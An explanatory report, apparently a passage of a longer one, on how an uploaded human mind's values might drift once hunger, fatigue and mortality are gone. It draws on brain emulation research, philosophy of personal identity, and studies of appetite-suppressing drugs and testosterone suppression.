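# How the values of an uploaded human mind might change, and whether enhancement in stages could preserve the original person

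## Background on uploaded minds, values and identity

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer. The result, called an upload or a brain emulation, would be software that does the work of the person's neurons and carries on their memories, habits and concerns. Nobody has yet uploaded a human or any other animal. Philosophers have taken the idea seriously, partly because it might let a person outlive their body, and partly because software is much easier to change than living tissue.

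An uploaded mind need not get hungry, tire or age. It might also gain intelligence and memory, or the means to adjust its own motives. Any of these changes could alter what the mind cares about, perhaps so much that the human who agreed to the procedure would have been appalled by the result. One proposed safeguard is to enhance the mind in small steps, with time between them for it to reflect on what it is becoming. Whether that would work depends partly on facts about brains and partly on what "value" and "the same person" mean.

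### Two routes from brain to computer

*Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), describes the scan-and-copy route, in which technicians freeze the brain and slice it into layers. They record where the neurons lie in each layer and how they connect, then load this data into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave. The procedure destroys the original brain. A scanner that could capture the same detail from outside the skull would spare the brain, but Chalmers saw no such technology on the way.

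This route depends on whether the fixed structure of a brain holds its owner's memories and character. According to Discover Magazine's *Reviving a Preserved Human Brain May Sound Far-Fetched*, 334 US physicians gave an average estimate of 25.5 percent for the chance that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information for later revival. Neuroscientists in a 2025 survey had put the chance at 40 percent.

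The other route replaces the brain piece by piece. A microscopic device attaches to one neuron, builds a model of that neuron's behaviour and connections, and takes over its function. It then moves on to the next. If every replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, the person keeps talking and acting as they otherwise would, and need not notice the change. Chalmers supposes that the process might take hours or years. At the end, a computer runs the whole mind.

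Scanning a brain and replacing its neurons both lead to the same kind of program. The choice between them may affect whether the upload is the original person. It matters less for preserving the person's values, which depends mainly on accuracy, because careless replacement of neurons could distort a mind as badly as a careless scan.

### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation from an emulation. A simulation matches what a brain does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of the behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the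 memory or report that it was absent. Similarly, a simulation might repeat a person's professed values in familiar situations but depart from them in new ones.

The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 would be a simulation by this standard. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, which they hope to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. Such imaging does not resolve single neurons, and a model of what 100 brains have in common would not be a copy of any one person.

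Emulation needs a wiring map, or connectome, and the largest complete one by number of neurons comes from a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 500,000 times as many. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and a similar volume of human cortex that amounts to 0.00007 percent of the brain. Software found around 16,000 cells in the human sample, but experts had fully checked only 104 of them, at more than three and a half hours each. At that pace, checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years, which is why researchers put so much hope in automating the work.

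A map of connections also leaves out much of how the brain uses them. To learn how the neurons behave, researchers have to record them in a living animal. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The highest figure Zanichelli and colleagues give is about 80 percent of the brain, in larval zebrafish.

Even so, wiring alone carries a lot of information. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the adult fly brain from the connections between more than 127,000 neurons, with each neuron highly simplified. They tuned only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, most of them about feeding and grooming.

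In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply from the same month, disputes the claim. The brain model only selects from a few actions, such as walking forward or grooming, and separate controllers already able to perform those actions move the body. A few hand-written rules in place of the brain model would have produced much the same video. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal change are largely missing. A real fly responds differently to the same stimulus when it is hungry, sated or ready to mate. These omissions are serious for the study of values because they include most of what makes an animal want one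 thing rather than another.

Simulations have already matched the human brain in number of neurons. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues cover has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. But its builders had no wiring map of a human brain, so they used brain scans to estimate how likely one small block of tissue was to connect with another, and filled in the connections from those estimates. If a person's memories and attachments lie in particular connections between particular neurons, the model does not reproduce the memories or attachments of any real person.

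Researchers disagree somewhat about what is holding brain emulation back. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, puts more weight on the difficulty of building working models from the data and testing them. It holds that no validated model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. These problems overlap in practice, since researchers would need better recordings to validate any model. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that simulating a fruit fly or zebrafish brain was three to eight years away, and a human brain a few decades away. Those estimates come from people who work on the problem, and the human figure requires a very large extrapolation.

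### A new substrate, a new body and new abilities

Discussions of uploaded life often run together three changes that could happen separately.

One possible source of change in an uploaded mind's values is the move from cells to computer hardware. Chalmers considers an upload in which every relevant part of the brain has a computational counterpart with exactly the same inputs and outputs. If such an upload is possible, the change of hardware by itself gives the mind no reason to want anything new.

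The upload also needs an artificial or virtual body and surroundings to live in. Someone has to decide which signals reach the mind and what triggers them. The fly models give a crude picture of how much freedom that decision allows. According to Infobae's *Una copia digital del cerebro de una mosca ya juega Doom* (2026), the engineer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation based on the male fly's wiring to a cryptocurrency account. Gains in the account trigger a reward signal linked to 15 neurons, and losses activate two neurons involved in aversion. The fly's wiring did not require these links. The designers of an upload's simulated body would face a similar choice about what should feel good or bad to a person.

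Enhancement increases some ability of a mind, whereas uploading aims to copy the mind as it is. Chalmers treats enhancement as a later step, after the mind has been uploaded. A person could have one without the other, since a drug or an implant might enhance a biological brain, and an upload might stay at its original level permanently. This report counts running the same program on a faster computer as enhancement, because it lets the mind do more thinking in a day even though the program is unchanged.

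Distinguishing copying faults from problems with the simulated body helps in tracing why an upload's values have changed. A copying fault calls for a better scan, but neither a better scan nor slower enhancement would fix a problem with the simulated body.

An exact copy would start with the original's values. Values show up in what a person chooses, feels and regrets, and a copy that reproduced all the workings of the brain would reproduce those dispositions too. The upload's values might then change as it lives in its new conditions and perhaps modifies itself.

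A real copy might be inexact. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argues that random errors in single neurons would probably cancel out, but that a missing signalling pathway could push the whole brain into a different state, much as a tiny amount of LSD does. Another replies that LSD visibly affects even small groups of neurons in a dish, so tests on small samples would catch such an error. This seems right for large errors that somebody thinks to look for, but the tests might miss a subtler change, such as a slight dulling of affection.

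### Terminal values, instrumental values and value drift

Suppose a woman takes the same bus every Sunday to visit her father. She values the bus instrumentally, or only as a means to something else, and she values her father's company terminally, or for its own sake. If he moves in next door, she will stop caring about the bus timetable, but nobody would call that a deep change in her values, whereas ceasing to care about him would be one.

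Value drift is change over time in a mind's terminal values, whether or not the earlier mind would have approved. The term is neutral and covers both moral growth and corruption.

People can come to value a means as an end. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people who first want money for what it buys may come to want it for itself. So a change that at first affects only what an upload values as a means could eventually affect what it values as an end.

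It also matters how a value changes. Imagine the woman has become an upload and no longer loves her father. In one version, she has come to believe that he was cruel to her brother for years. In another, a technician adjusting the program that governs her moods has weakened her capacity for attachment. The outcome may look the same from outside, but in the first version she can give a reason for the change, and her affection might well return if the belief turned out to be false. In the second, nothing she could learn about her father would undo the change.

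Some changes to a person's mind come through evidence she can weigh, while others bypass her judgement altogether. Both kinds alter the brain, since even learning strengthens and weakens connections between neurons. Many changes fall somewhere between the two, as when a long illness makes someone both wiser and more irritable.

Uploading could blur the line further, because a technician might directly install the connections that a true discovery would have produced. She would then wake up knowing about her brother without having found anything out. This may not count as learning, but it is closer to learning if she can still examine the evidence and reject the belief. Even then, she would have to trust that the technician had left her judgement alone.

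David Hume held that reason alone cannot produce a desire, which raises a further doubt about whether learning can change terminal values at all. A follower of Hume could say that the woman's discovery moved her only because she already cared about her brother, or about kindness, and that her most basic values did not change. If all changes through learning work like this, a change in someone's deepest values always has some other cause, and an upload might have reason to distrust it. But people do seem to acquire new ends through experience, for instance by having a child, and it is hard to show that an older end explains every case.

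### Staying the same person and keeping the same character

The standard vocabulary for describing how much of a person lasts through value drift comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit defines psychological connectedness as the holding of direct psychological links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience from years ago, carrying out an intention formed last week, or still having a childhood desire. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of links is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person.

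Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections, and its two ends may share very little. Suppose a person keeps 90 percent of their psychological connections from each year to the next, losing old and new ones at the same rate. After *n* years, the remaining share is 0.9 to the power *n*. That is 48 percent after seven years, already below Parfit's threshold, and about half of one percent after fifty. Yet each year remains strongly connected to the one before it, so continuity never breaks. Real memories do not fade so evenly, but continuity can still last through any number of steps while connectedness to the original person declines.

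Being the same person is different from keeping the same character. Chalmers uses the older philosophical distinction between numerical identity, which means being the same thing, and qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of someone would have that person's character and values without being that person. Most people also think that a reckless boy and the cautious old man he becomes are one person, although the man has kept few of the boy's values.

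Some people would give more weight to their values. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estates to the peasants but fears that age will make him selfish. He signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and asks her to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. This could be a claim about identity, or an emphatic way of saying that he cares more about his ideals than about living on without them. Either way, it would not reassure him to hear that the selfish old landowner would still be the same man. A person considering enhancement might likewise want to know what the later mind would care about, as well as whether it would be theirs.

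This discussion assumes that an upload can be conscious, and so that there is someone to have values in the full sense. Some philosophers hold that consciousness is essentially biological and that no computer program could have it. Chalmers thinks it more likely that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material, but he grants that we are nowhere near an agreed theory of consciousness that could settle the question.

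## What losing hunger, fatigue and mortality could do to a person's values

An accurate copy of a hungry woman's brain would wake up hungry. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that the upload's own experiences would then shape it. Those experiences would include years in which it never has to eat, rest or expect death.

### How an upload could stop being hungry, tired or mortal

Hunger depends on organs that a brain scan leaves out. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which increases appetite, and fat tissue releases leptin, which reduces it. Nerves from the gut carry signals about how full it is. The hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, combines all these signals. Anyone who builds an upload without a stomach still has to decide what signals its hypothalamus will receive. They could supply those of a person who has just had lunch, so that the upload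 always feels comfortably full, or they could supply none. They could also remove the circuits for hunger, which would deliberately edit the upload's desires.

Giving an uploaded brain no bodily signals may be risky. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), the brain infers what the body needs by estimating the hidden bodily state that would explain the signals it receives, and it also predicts future needs and prepares for them. Without signals, a brain that works this way might settle on a wrong estimate, perhaps that the body was in serious danger, instead of feeling content, and it would receive nothing to correct the error. So the calm upload people usually imagine would exist only if someone had carefully designed its inputs.

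Tiredness arises partly in the brain. As neurons work, a chemical called adenosine builds up around them and makes a person sleepy. Coffee keeps people awake by blocking its effect. An emulation detailed enough to include this process would get tired at the end of the day whatever body it had. Making it tireless would require changing the program, which would count as enhancement.

An upload would not have to age, and backups could protect it against most accidents. It could still die, because hardware fails, owners stop paying for electricity, and anyone with the right access could delete the program and its backups. But it would lose the expectation of dying within eighty or ninety years, around which people plan their lives.

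### The dispute over Maslow's pyramid

In a 2013 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote that as a high-fidelity upload he would want roughly the same things he already wanted, and that someone altruistic towards humanity before uploading would probably remain so. His opponent replied that if only the mind were copied faithfully, hunger, thirst and tiredness would disappear. Citing Maslow's pyramid, the opponent argued that physiological needs largely define people, so a being without them would be a new type of agent and would not want what humans want. It might also lose its allegiance to humanity.

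The pyramid of needs is a popular picture of a theory that the psychologist Abraham Maslow published in 1943. He ranked human needs from food and sleep at the bottom, through safety, love and esteem, to the fulfilment of one's abilities at the top. He also held that once a need is satisfied, it stops governing behaviour and the needs above it take over. On his account, a person who never goes hungry will care more about love and achievement, which are human things to want. The pyramid is therefore weak support for the claim that losing bodily needs would make a person's values less human. However, Maslow thought a satisfied need stays in the background and can take over again if, for example, food runs out, which would not happen to an upload that cannot get hungry.

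Another participant in the exchange argued similarly that food and shelter seldom dominate the goals of a comfortable modern student, yet nobody thinks the student less human for it. The opponent answered that sleeping, eating, sex and exercise fill most of the day, and that earning enough to support a family dominates the rest. The participant granted that earning a living takes a lot of time and matters to a person's self-image, but argued that it is so far removed from the underlying bodily need that replacing rent with a bill for computer time would change little.

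The student's defender seems to have the stronger argument. The hours someone spends on an activity are a poor measure of how much they value it, since a person may sleep for a third of their life and care very little about sleep. But the example leaves out that the student has a body that will get hungry if lunch is four hours late, and has grown up knowing this.

Another reply was that designers can choose what an upload experiences. If hunger or boredom turns out to be essential to wanting what humans want, they should build uploads that get hungry or bored. The opponent conceded that an upload with all the typical human limitations would probably have human wants, but still denied that it would be human, because a simulated piece of wood is not wood. If both sides accept that such an upload would probably have human wants, they disagree only about the word "human", and what happens to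 an upload's values depends on how people build it and what it experiences afterward.

Wei Dai's prediction is most convincing for the first few minutes after uploading. One participant pointed out that an altruistic person would still be altruistic just after waking as an upload. Another worried that by the 999,999th minute, nearly two years later, this altruism might have drifted if it depended on empathy with other humans.

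Such drift might happen in three ways. Bodily signals may stop, so the desires built on them fade. The upload may satisfy its needs without effort, so work, money and safety lose their practical point. And it may no longer share the vulnerability of people with bodies, which could weaken its sympathy for them. How much this matters depends on whether the affected value is terminal or instrumental. A rough test is to imagine the person getting the same result by other means and ask whether they would feel anything was missing.

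### Desires built on bodily signals

People learn to want things that have satisfied a need before. Someone who has often bought bread when hungry comes to like the smell of a bakery. Such learned responses weaken when the reward stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. An upload that never got hungry might go on enjoying the smell for months and then gradually stop noticing bakeries.

Some of these losses would be of terminal values, since many people enjoy eating for its own sake and not just for nutrition. A cold drink after an afternoon of digging is good largely because it relieves thirst and tiredness, so an upload that felt neither could not have that pleasure in the same form. Still, a person can lose a taste for bread and beer and keep most of their character. To establish that an upload would want quite different things, the opponent in the LessWrong exchange would have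 to show that the rest of a person's values also depend on appetites.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often become independent of the needs from which they grew. One of his examples was a former sailor who craves the sea, although he first went there only to earn a living. If Allport was right, an upload could keep ambitions that began in childhood hunger or fear long after both had gone. But the sailor still had a working body and presumably felt the craving in it, so the example may not apply to an upload.

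### Work, money and time

A woman who drives a delivery van only to pay for food and rent would stop caring about wages if she no longer needed food or housing. She would lose nothing she values for its own sake.

An upload might still have practical worries. It would need computing power, electricity and protection from tampering, and whoever owned the hardware would have more power over it than a landlord has over a tenant. Unless these needs were met securely and for free, the upload would still have reason to value money and safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a world where nobody's effort serves any practical purpose.

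Abundance would be harder on people who want to be useful. A doctor may value healing the sick for its own sake, not for the salary or status. If nobody falls ill any more, her value has not changed, but she can no longer act on it. She might then spend years missing the work, stop caring about it, or find someone who needs her in another way. Her terminal value depends on other people's needs, so she could lose the chance to act on it even if her own body were perfectly simulated.

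The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* raises a more general worry, that technology can damage something people hold dear by removing a constraint it depended on. The essay begins with a person who always knows the best way to satisfy their desires and has the willpower to follow it. This person would have only one reasonable action in any situation, and might lose the sense of choosing freely. Fatigue is a more ordinary constraint of the same kind. An exhausted father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby gives up sleep he badly wants. A tireless upload could get up just as promptly without that sacrifice. He might love the baby as much as before, but he would have fewer occasions to give something up for it.

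Several philosophers have argued that mortality is a constraint that shapes people's values. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argues that people have to decide what matters most because they don't have time to do everything, and that an endless life would remove much of the reason to decide. Martha Nussbaum, in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), observes that the Greek gods could not be courageous in the way mortals can, because they never risked death.

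These arguments apply only partly to an upload, because some things in its life would still end. A daughter is six years old for only one year, and an ageless parent who puts off spending time with her will miss that year just as a mortal one would. Losing a deadline also doesn't by itself change what anyone cares about. A man who has always meant to learn the cello may never start if he has centuries to do it. He would still value learning it, although that value may not last if he never acts on it.

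Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that someone who lived long enough with a fixed character would run out of things to want and become bored and cold. An upload could perhaps escape the boredom by letting its character change, but that would mean accepting value drift.

### Sympathy with people who still have bodies

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *Emile* (1762) that kings feel no pity for their subjects because they never expect to be ordinary men. He thought people pity only the misfortunes they think they could suffer themselves. An upload would be exempt from famine, cancer and old age, so on Rousseau's view it should come to feel less pity for people who suffer from them.

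Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) contains a good counterexample. Smith noted that someone who reads the journal of a siege does not get hungry, but can imagine being in the starving people's situation and share some of their grief and fear. An upload would also have an advantage over Rousseau's king, because it would remember having been hungry and ill.

An upload's memory of hunger and fatigue might not always be enough for it to understand people who still feel them. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) suggests that people may use internal models of their own bodies to understand what others are doing, intending and experiencing. If an upload's model of its body came to differ greatly from a human one, it might get worse at reading the people it once understood. It could still care about them, just as people who have never missed a meal give to famine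 relief. But it would be prompted less often to turn that general concern into help for a particular person.

Human solidarity is partly self-interested. Neighbours who help each other after a flood are partly insuring themselves against the next one, and an upload that no flood could reach would not have that reason to help. If it helps anyway, it cares about the neighbours for their own sake. Rousseau's point is most worrying for people whose concern for others was mainly a kind of insurance, and few people can be sure how much of their own concern is insurance.

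### A parent who cooks for the family

Suppose a father has cooked dinner for his two children almost every evening for ten years. He cooks because the children need to eat and he is hungry himself. It is also cheaper than buying meals, he enjoys it, and dinner is when the children talk to him.

Now he becomes an upload with a robot body and no appetite, while the children stay as they are. He no longer gets hungry at six o'clock, so he has to remember that the children do, perhaps with the help of an alarm. He has lost the pleasure of tasting the soup, which he valued for its own sake, so he seasons it by following the recipe. He still cares about the children, as he shows by getting up to cook.

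A year later he has begun ordering pizza. If he still sits with the children while they eat, he has lost little more than his interest in cooking. But if he has stopped coming to the table and does not mind, his love for them has changed, and he never loved them as a means to anything else.

If the whole family uploads and nobody needs food, however, feeding the children and saving money both lose their point. The father might say he misses the conversation, and the family could arrange to talk at some other time. But hunger used to bring them into one room every evening without anyone arranging it. If they have to decide each day to meet, they may meet less often, know less about one another and, after some years, care less about one another.

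The test for terminal value would have missed this danger because it covers only the father's reasons for loving his children. Hunger was never one of those reasons, but it helped sustain his love. Losing a need can therefore do its worst damage indirectly, by ending a habit that nobody valued much in itself. A practical precaution would be to replace such habits before removing the need that sustained them.

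### Whether caring requires a body to look after

The father still felt something for his children after he lost his appetite, though some theories of emotion cast doubt on whether he would. William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, so that people are afraid because they tremble. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that when someone considers a choice, bodily reactions learned from earlier outcomes mark some options as good or bad. People who lack these reactions may reason well and still decide badly. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Being You* (2021), describes emotions and moods as the brain's perception of how well it is keeping the body alive.

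Some recent work on biology and AI makes similar claims. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* places the system that regulates the body's internal state at the top of the brain's functional hierarchy, where it strongly influences thought and feeling. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* treats signals from inside the body as fundamentally different from sights and sounds, because an animal must actively control them to survive. For example, a person can't safely ignore falling blood sugar the way they can ignore the view from a window.

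If these theories are right, an upload might lose much more than appetite. With nothing to regulate, it might learn that its daughter was in trouble, understand exactly what that meant and feel no alarm.

People paralysed from the neck down still love and worry, but their brains receive many signals from the body, because the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord and hormones travel in the blood. An upload without any simulated body would receive none of these signals, so their experience is not enough to show that it would keep such emotions.

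Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, have a better reply. They can accept that bodily signals shape emotion, for which there is plenty of evidence, but deny that the signals have to come from flesh. Damasio's own theory gives them some support, because he proposed that the brain can represent a bodily reaction without waiting for the body to have it. He also considered a brain in a vat whose nerve endings received imitations of the body's signals. He suspected that it might have some sort of mind, but said that the experimenter would then have built a substitute body. An upload's designers could accept this point and build a substitute body for the upload.

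A simulated body would not satisfy Seth, who doubts that simulating a living thing is enough to produce feeling, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. Functionalists usually answer that some things do survive simulation. For example, a simulated calculator gives real answers. No experiment has settled whether simulating fear would produce real fear. Either way, a sufficiently accurate simulated body should keep the upload choosing and acting as the original would, but if Seth is right, the upload would go on looking after its daughter without feeling anything for her.

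### What a simulated body would have to supply

The most obvious remedy for the loss of bodily signals is to simulate the body. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early technical plan for uploading, assumes that an emulation would need the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it. It calls the choice of which properties to reproduce a crucial issue. Its chapter on body simulation is only two pages long, compared with fifteen pages on scanning.

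Gizmodo explained, in an article prepared with Sandberg's help, that an upload's body need not be real as long as it performs all the critical functions of a physical one. Deciding which functions are critical is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues hold that designers must convert light, sound and body-wide chemical signals, such as hormones and neuropeptides, into inputs to the brain model. They think a virtual body in a virtual environment can do this, and compare it to a cochlear implant, which turns sound into signals for the auditory nerve.

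Hormones would probably need the most attention, since they alter many parts of the brain at once. Even with a perfect copy of the brain, an upload would soon want different things if its simulated blood carried a steady dose of cocaine. A simulated body would also need a heart, lungs and gut that respond to what the mind is doing. When a person is about to run, the brain speeds up the heart in advance, and nerves then signal how fast it is beating. If the simulation only played a recording of a steady heartbeat, that signal would not match the brain's prediction whenever the upload was frightened. Tiredness would likewise have to follow exertion, with aching muscles as well as the sleepiness that the brain produces itself.

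Present knowledge falls well short of this. Brains use hundreds of signalling chemicals of the kind that adjust mood and motivation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15 of them, and that most brain models leave these chemicals out. They also list hormones among the factors whose importance for emulation is uncertain.

An uploaded person's new body might also differ from the old one. A brain scan does not record how quickly a particular man's stomach empties or how strongly his heart reacts to bad news. If nobody measured these things while he was alive, the designers would have to use averages, and a man who had always been a nervous, picky eater might wake up with a steady pulse and a hearty appetite. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an emulated brain and its body to work together better as one adapts to the other. Which one adapts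 matters greatly to someone who wants to keep their values, because engineers can adjust the body without changing the person, whereas a brain that adapts to the wrong body has itself changed.

Neither technical plan addresses how much of this a person's character requires. The workshop behind the 2008 roadmap set aside questions of identity and ethics, and the 2025 report does not discuss preserving personality.

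### Hunger with an off switch

Even a perfect simulated body would differ from a biological one if its owner could turn off its needs. Someone fasting for a day feels real hunger but knows there is food in the kitchen, while a person in a famine also fears that the hunger will not end. An upload that could turn off its hunger at any moment would feel hunger as the person fasting does. That might be enough to preserve its enjoyment of food, but it would do much less to preserve its sense of sharing the vulnerability of people who cannot stop being hungry.

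Simulated hunger alone would not give an upload a reason to earn a living. If virtual food appeared whenever the upload wanted it, the upload could feel hungry without needing to work. Designers would have to make the food scarce to restore that need, and the upload would know they had done so on purpose. Some people might accept this as they accept the rules of a game, but others would find it hard to take seriously a shortage that a technician could end instantly.

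Being able to switch hunger off also creates a bias towards leaving it off. A hungry upload has an obvious motive to turn hunger off, but afterwards it has only the memory of enjoying meals to motivate it to turn hunger back on. It might switch hunger off for a busy week, intending to restore it, and a year later see no reason to do so.

One solution is to give someone else control of the switch, as Parfit's young nobleman gave his wife the power to hold him to his promise. The upload could agree in advance that it may suspend hunger for a few days at a time, and for longer only with a friend's consent. This would make the need more like a human one, except that another person would control it. If the friend died, quarrelled with the upload or sold control of the switch, the upload could be left with a hunger that it could not satisfy and, unlike a starving human, could not die from.

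## Evidence from people whose drives or circumstances changed

Nobody has lived without hunger as an upload might, but millions of people now take drugs that reduce it. Cancer treatment removes some men's sexual desire, and spinal injuries stop many of the body's signals from reaching the brain. These cases are the closest available evidence about uploading, but each resembles it in only one respect, and everyone involved still had a living brain in an ageing body.

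### Appetite drugs and the desire to drink

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, but a dose of semaglutide lasts for days, so a person taking it is a rough model of an upload whose hypothalamus always receives the signals of someone who has just eaten. Bennett (2026) writes in *'We have no freaking clue' what weight-loss drugs are doing* that users report fewer nagging thoughts about food, and that some say they also drink and smoke less.

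Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults who were not trying to cut down. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on as many days. In a laboratory session, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink and paid them to delay starting it for up to 50 minutes. The drug made no difference to how long they waited or whether they drank at all. Among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less once they had started. So the drug seems to have made people want to stop sooner without making them less inclined to start.

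*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which tested a higher dose on people who wanted treatment. It enrolled 108 adults with obesity in Copenhagen and offered all of them therapy. At the start they were drinking heavily on about 17 days in 30. After 26 weeks the semaglutide group had about 12 fewer such days and the placebo group about 8 fewer. Craving, on a 30-point scale, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo. Much of the improvement therefore came from something other than the drug, such as the therapy or the participants' own determination. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial in which, much as in the 2025 trial, people drank about as often as before but less heavily.

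The reduction in drinking may not result from reduced hunger. Animal experiments cited by Klausen and colleagues suggest that semaglutide has to act on GLP-1 receptors in the brain to reduce drinking, and the brain makes its own GLP-1 in areas involved in reward and addiction. If one chemical signal affects both hunger and the desire to drink, engineers who meant to adjust only an upload's hunger could change its other desires too. But the Copenhagen trial could not rule out simpler explanations. More than half of the people on the drug had nausea, which makes most people want to drink less, and those who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more.

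There is little evidence that the drug affects desires other than those for food and alcohol. Hendershot and colleagues found that smokers on semaglutide cut down more than smokers on placebo, but their trial included only 13 smokers. Klausen and colleagues found no such difference among 31 smokers. Psychological health improved slightly more on the drug than on placebo, but overall quality of life did not.

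Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord (2026) tested general motivation more directly in *Computational phenotyping of effort-based decision-making in type-2 diabetes on and off semaglutide*. They compared 58 people with diabetes who took semaglutide with 54 who did not. Each person received 64 offers of points for clicking a mouse at a set speed, and could refuse any offer and get a single point for waiting. From these choices the researchers estimated how much a bigger reward attracted each person, how much extra effort put them off, and how ready they were to accept offers in general. The two groups did not differ reliably on any of these measures, or on questionnaires about apathy and loss of pleasure. Results also did not change among the 25 people on the drug who took the test both one day after an injection and six days after, when the drug's level had roughly halved.

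This is some reassurance that a weaker appetite does not make people stop caring about everything else. But the researchers did not assign the drug at random, and the people taking it had more advanced illness, which could have hidden an effect in either direction. Clicking for points is also very different from the things most people care about most.

Some users do report feeling flat or joyless, as Bennett notes. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide*, from July 2026, describes three people on a related drug whose symptoms resembled a loss of pleasure and later went away. Three cases without a comparison group cannot show how often this happens or whether the drug was responsible, but they suggest that an average could hide a few people whose loss extends well beyond appetite.

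The Copenhagen patients had asked for help with their drinking, so the drug moved their desires towards ones they already wanted to have. The participants in the 2025 trial also came to want alcohol less, but they had not asked for that change or endorsed it beforehand. A craving scale might not show this difference between the groups.

### Men who lose sexual desire

Testosterone helps prostate tumours grow, so doctors often suppress it with drugs or by removing the testicles. *Quality of Life and Sexual Health in the Aging of PCa Survivors*, a 2014 review, estimates that about half of men with prostate cancer have this treatment at some point, most of them for at least two or three years. That is much longer than the semaglutide trials, and the loss of desire can be much more complete. *Psychological Involvement in the Journey of a Patient with Localized Prostate Cancer*, a 2025 review,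 cites a meta-analysis in which the treatment made reduced libido five to six times as likely.

Many of these men miss the desire itself. In *Threat of Sexual Disqualification*, a study of gay and bisexual men with prostate cancer, 58 percent rated their sexual desire as fair, very poor or absent, and 65 percent called their level of desire a problem. Their treatments varied, so low testosterone explains only some of this. A 56-year-old man who had lost all libido called it "a profound change in identity". In *Sexuality in the light of awareness of approaching mortality*, a man near death remembered the injections that castrated him as one of the hardest blows he had suffered.

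The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. These men stopped wanting sex but still wished they wanted it. This is mildly encouraging for an upload that has switched off its hunger, because it suggests that someone can lose a desire and still see a reason to get it back. But the 56-year-old also thought it senseless to ask whether he had tried any sexual aids, and compared the question to asking a double amputee about his fingernails. He mourned his desire but had no interest in sex without it. An upload might similarly miss its love of food and still not bother to eat.

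The comparison between sex and hunger has limits. Sexual desire is part of many men's sense of manhood, and it matters to their partners, who may remind them of what they have lost. Few people attach that kind of importance to their appetite for food. The men also lost their desire because of cancer treatment, whereas an upload that chose to stop feeling hungry might be glad to be rid of it. And not all men lose their desire after treatment. *Psychosocial experiences of prostate cancer survivors after treatment* quotes a 76-year-old man who was unhappy with the sexual effects of treatment but whose desire was "still very much there".

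The 2014 review lists fatigue, depression, reduced intellectual ability and loss of vigour, as well as loss of libido, among the symptoms of suppressing testosterone. *Mental health after orchiectomy* reports that among 89 men whose testicles were removed, the share seeking psychiatric or psychological help rose from 10 percent before the operation to 21 percent after it. A man who is depressed and exhausted may see less of his friends without valuing them any less, and it is hard to separate the effects of the hormone loss from those of the cancer. Research on these patients has concentrated on sex, mood and body image, so there is little evidence about whether their politics, religious commitments or loyalties changed, though people would probably have noticed if the treatment regularly made devoted fathers indifferent.

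### Emotion after spinal cord injury

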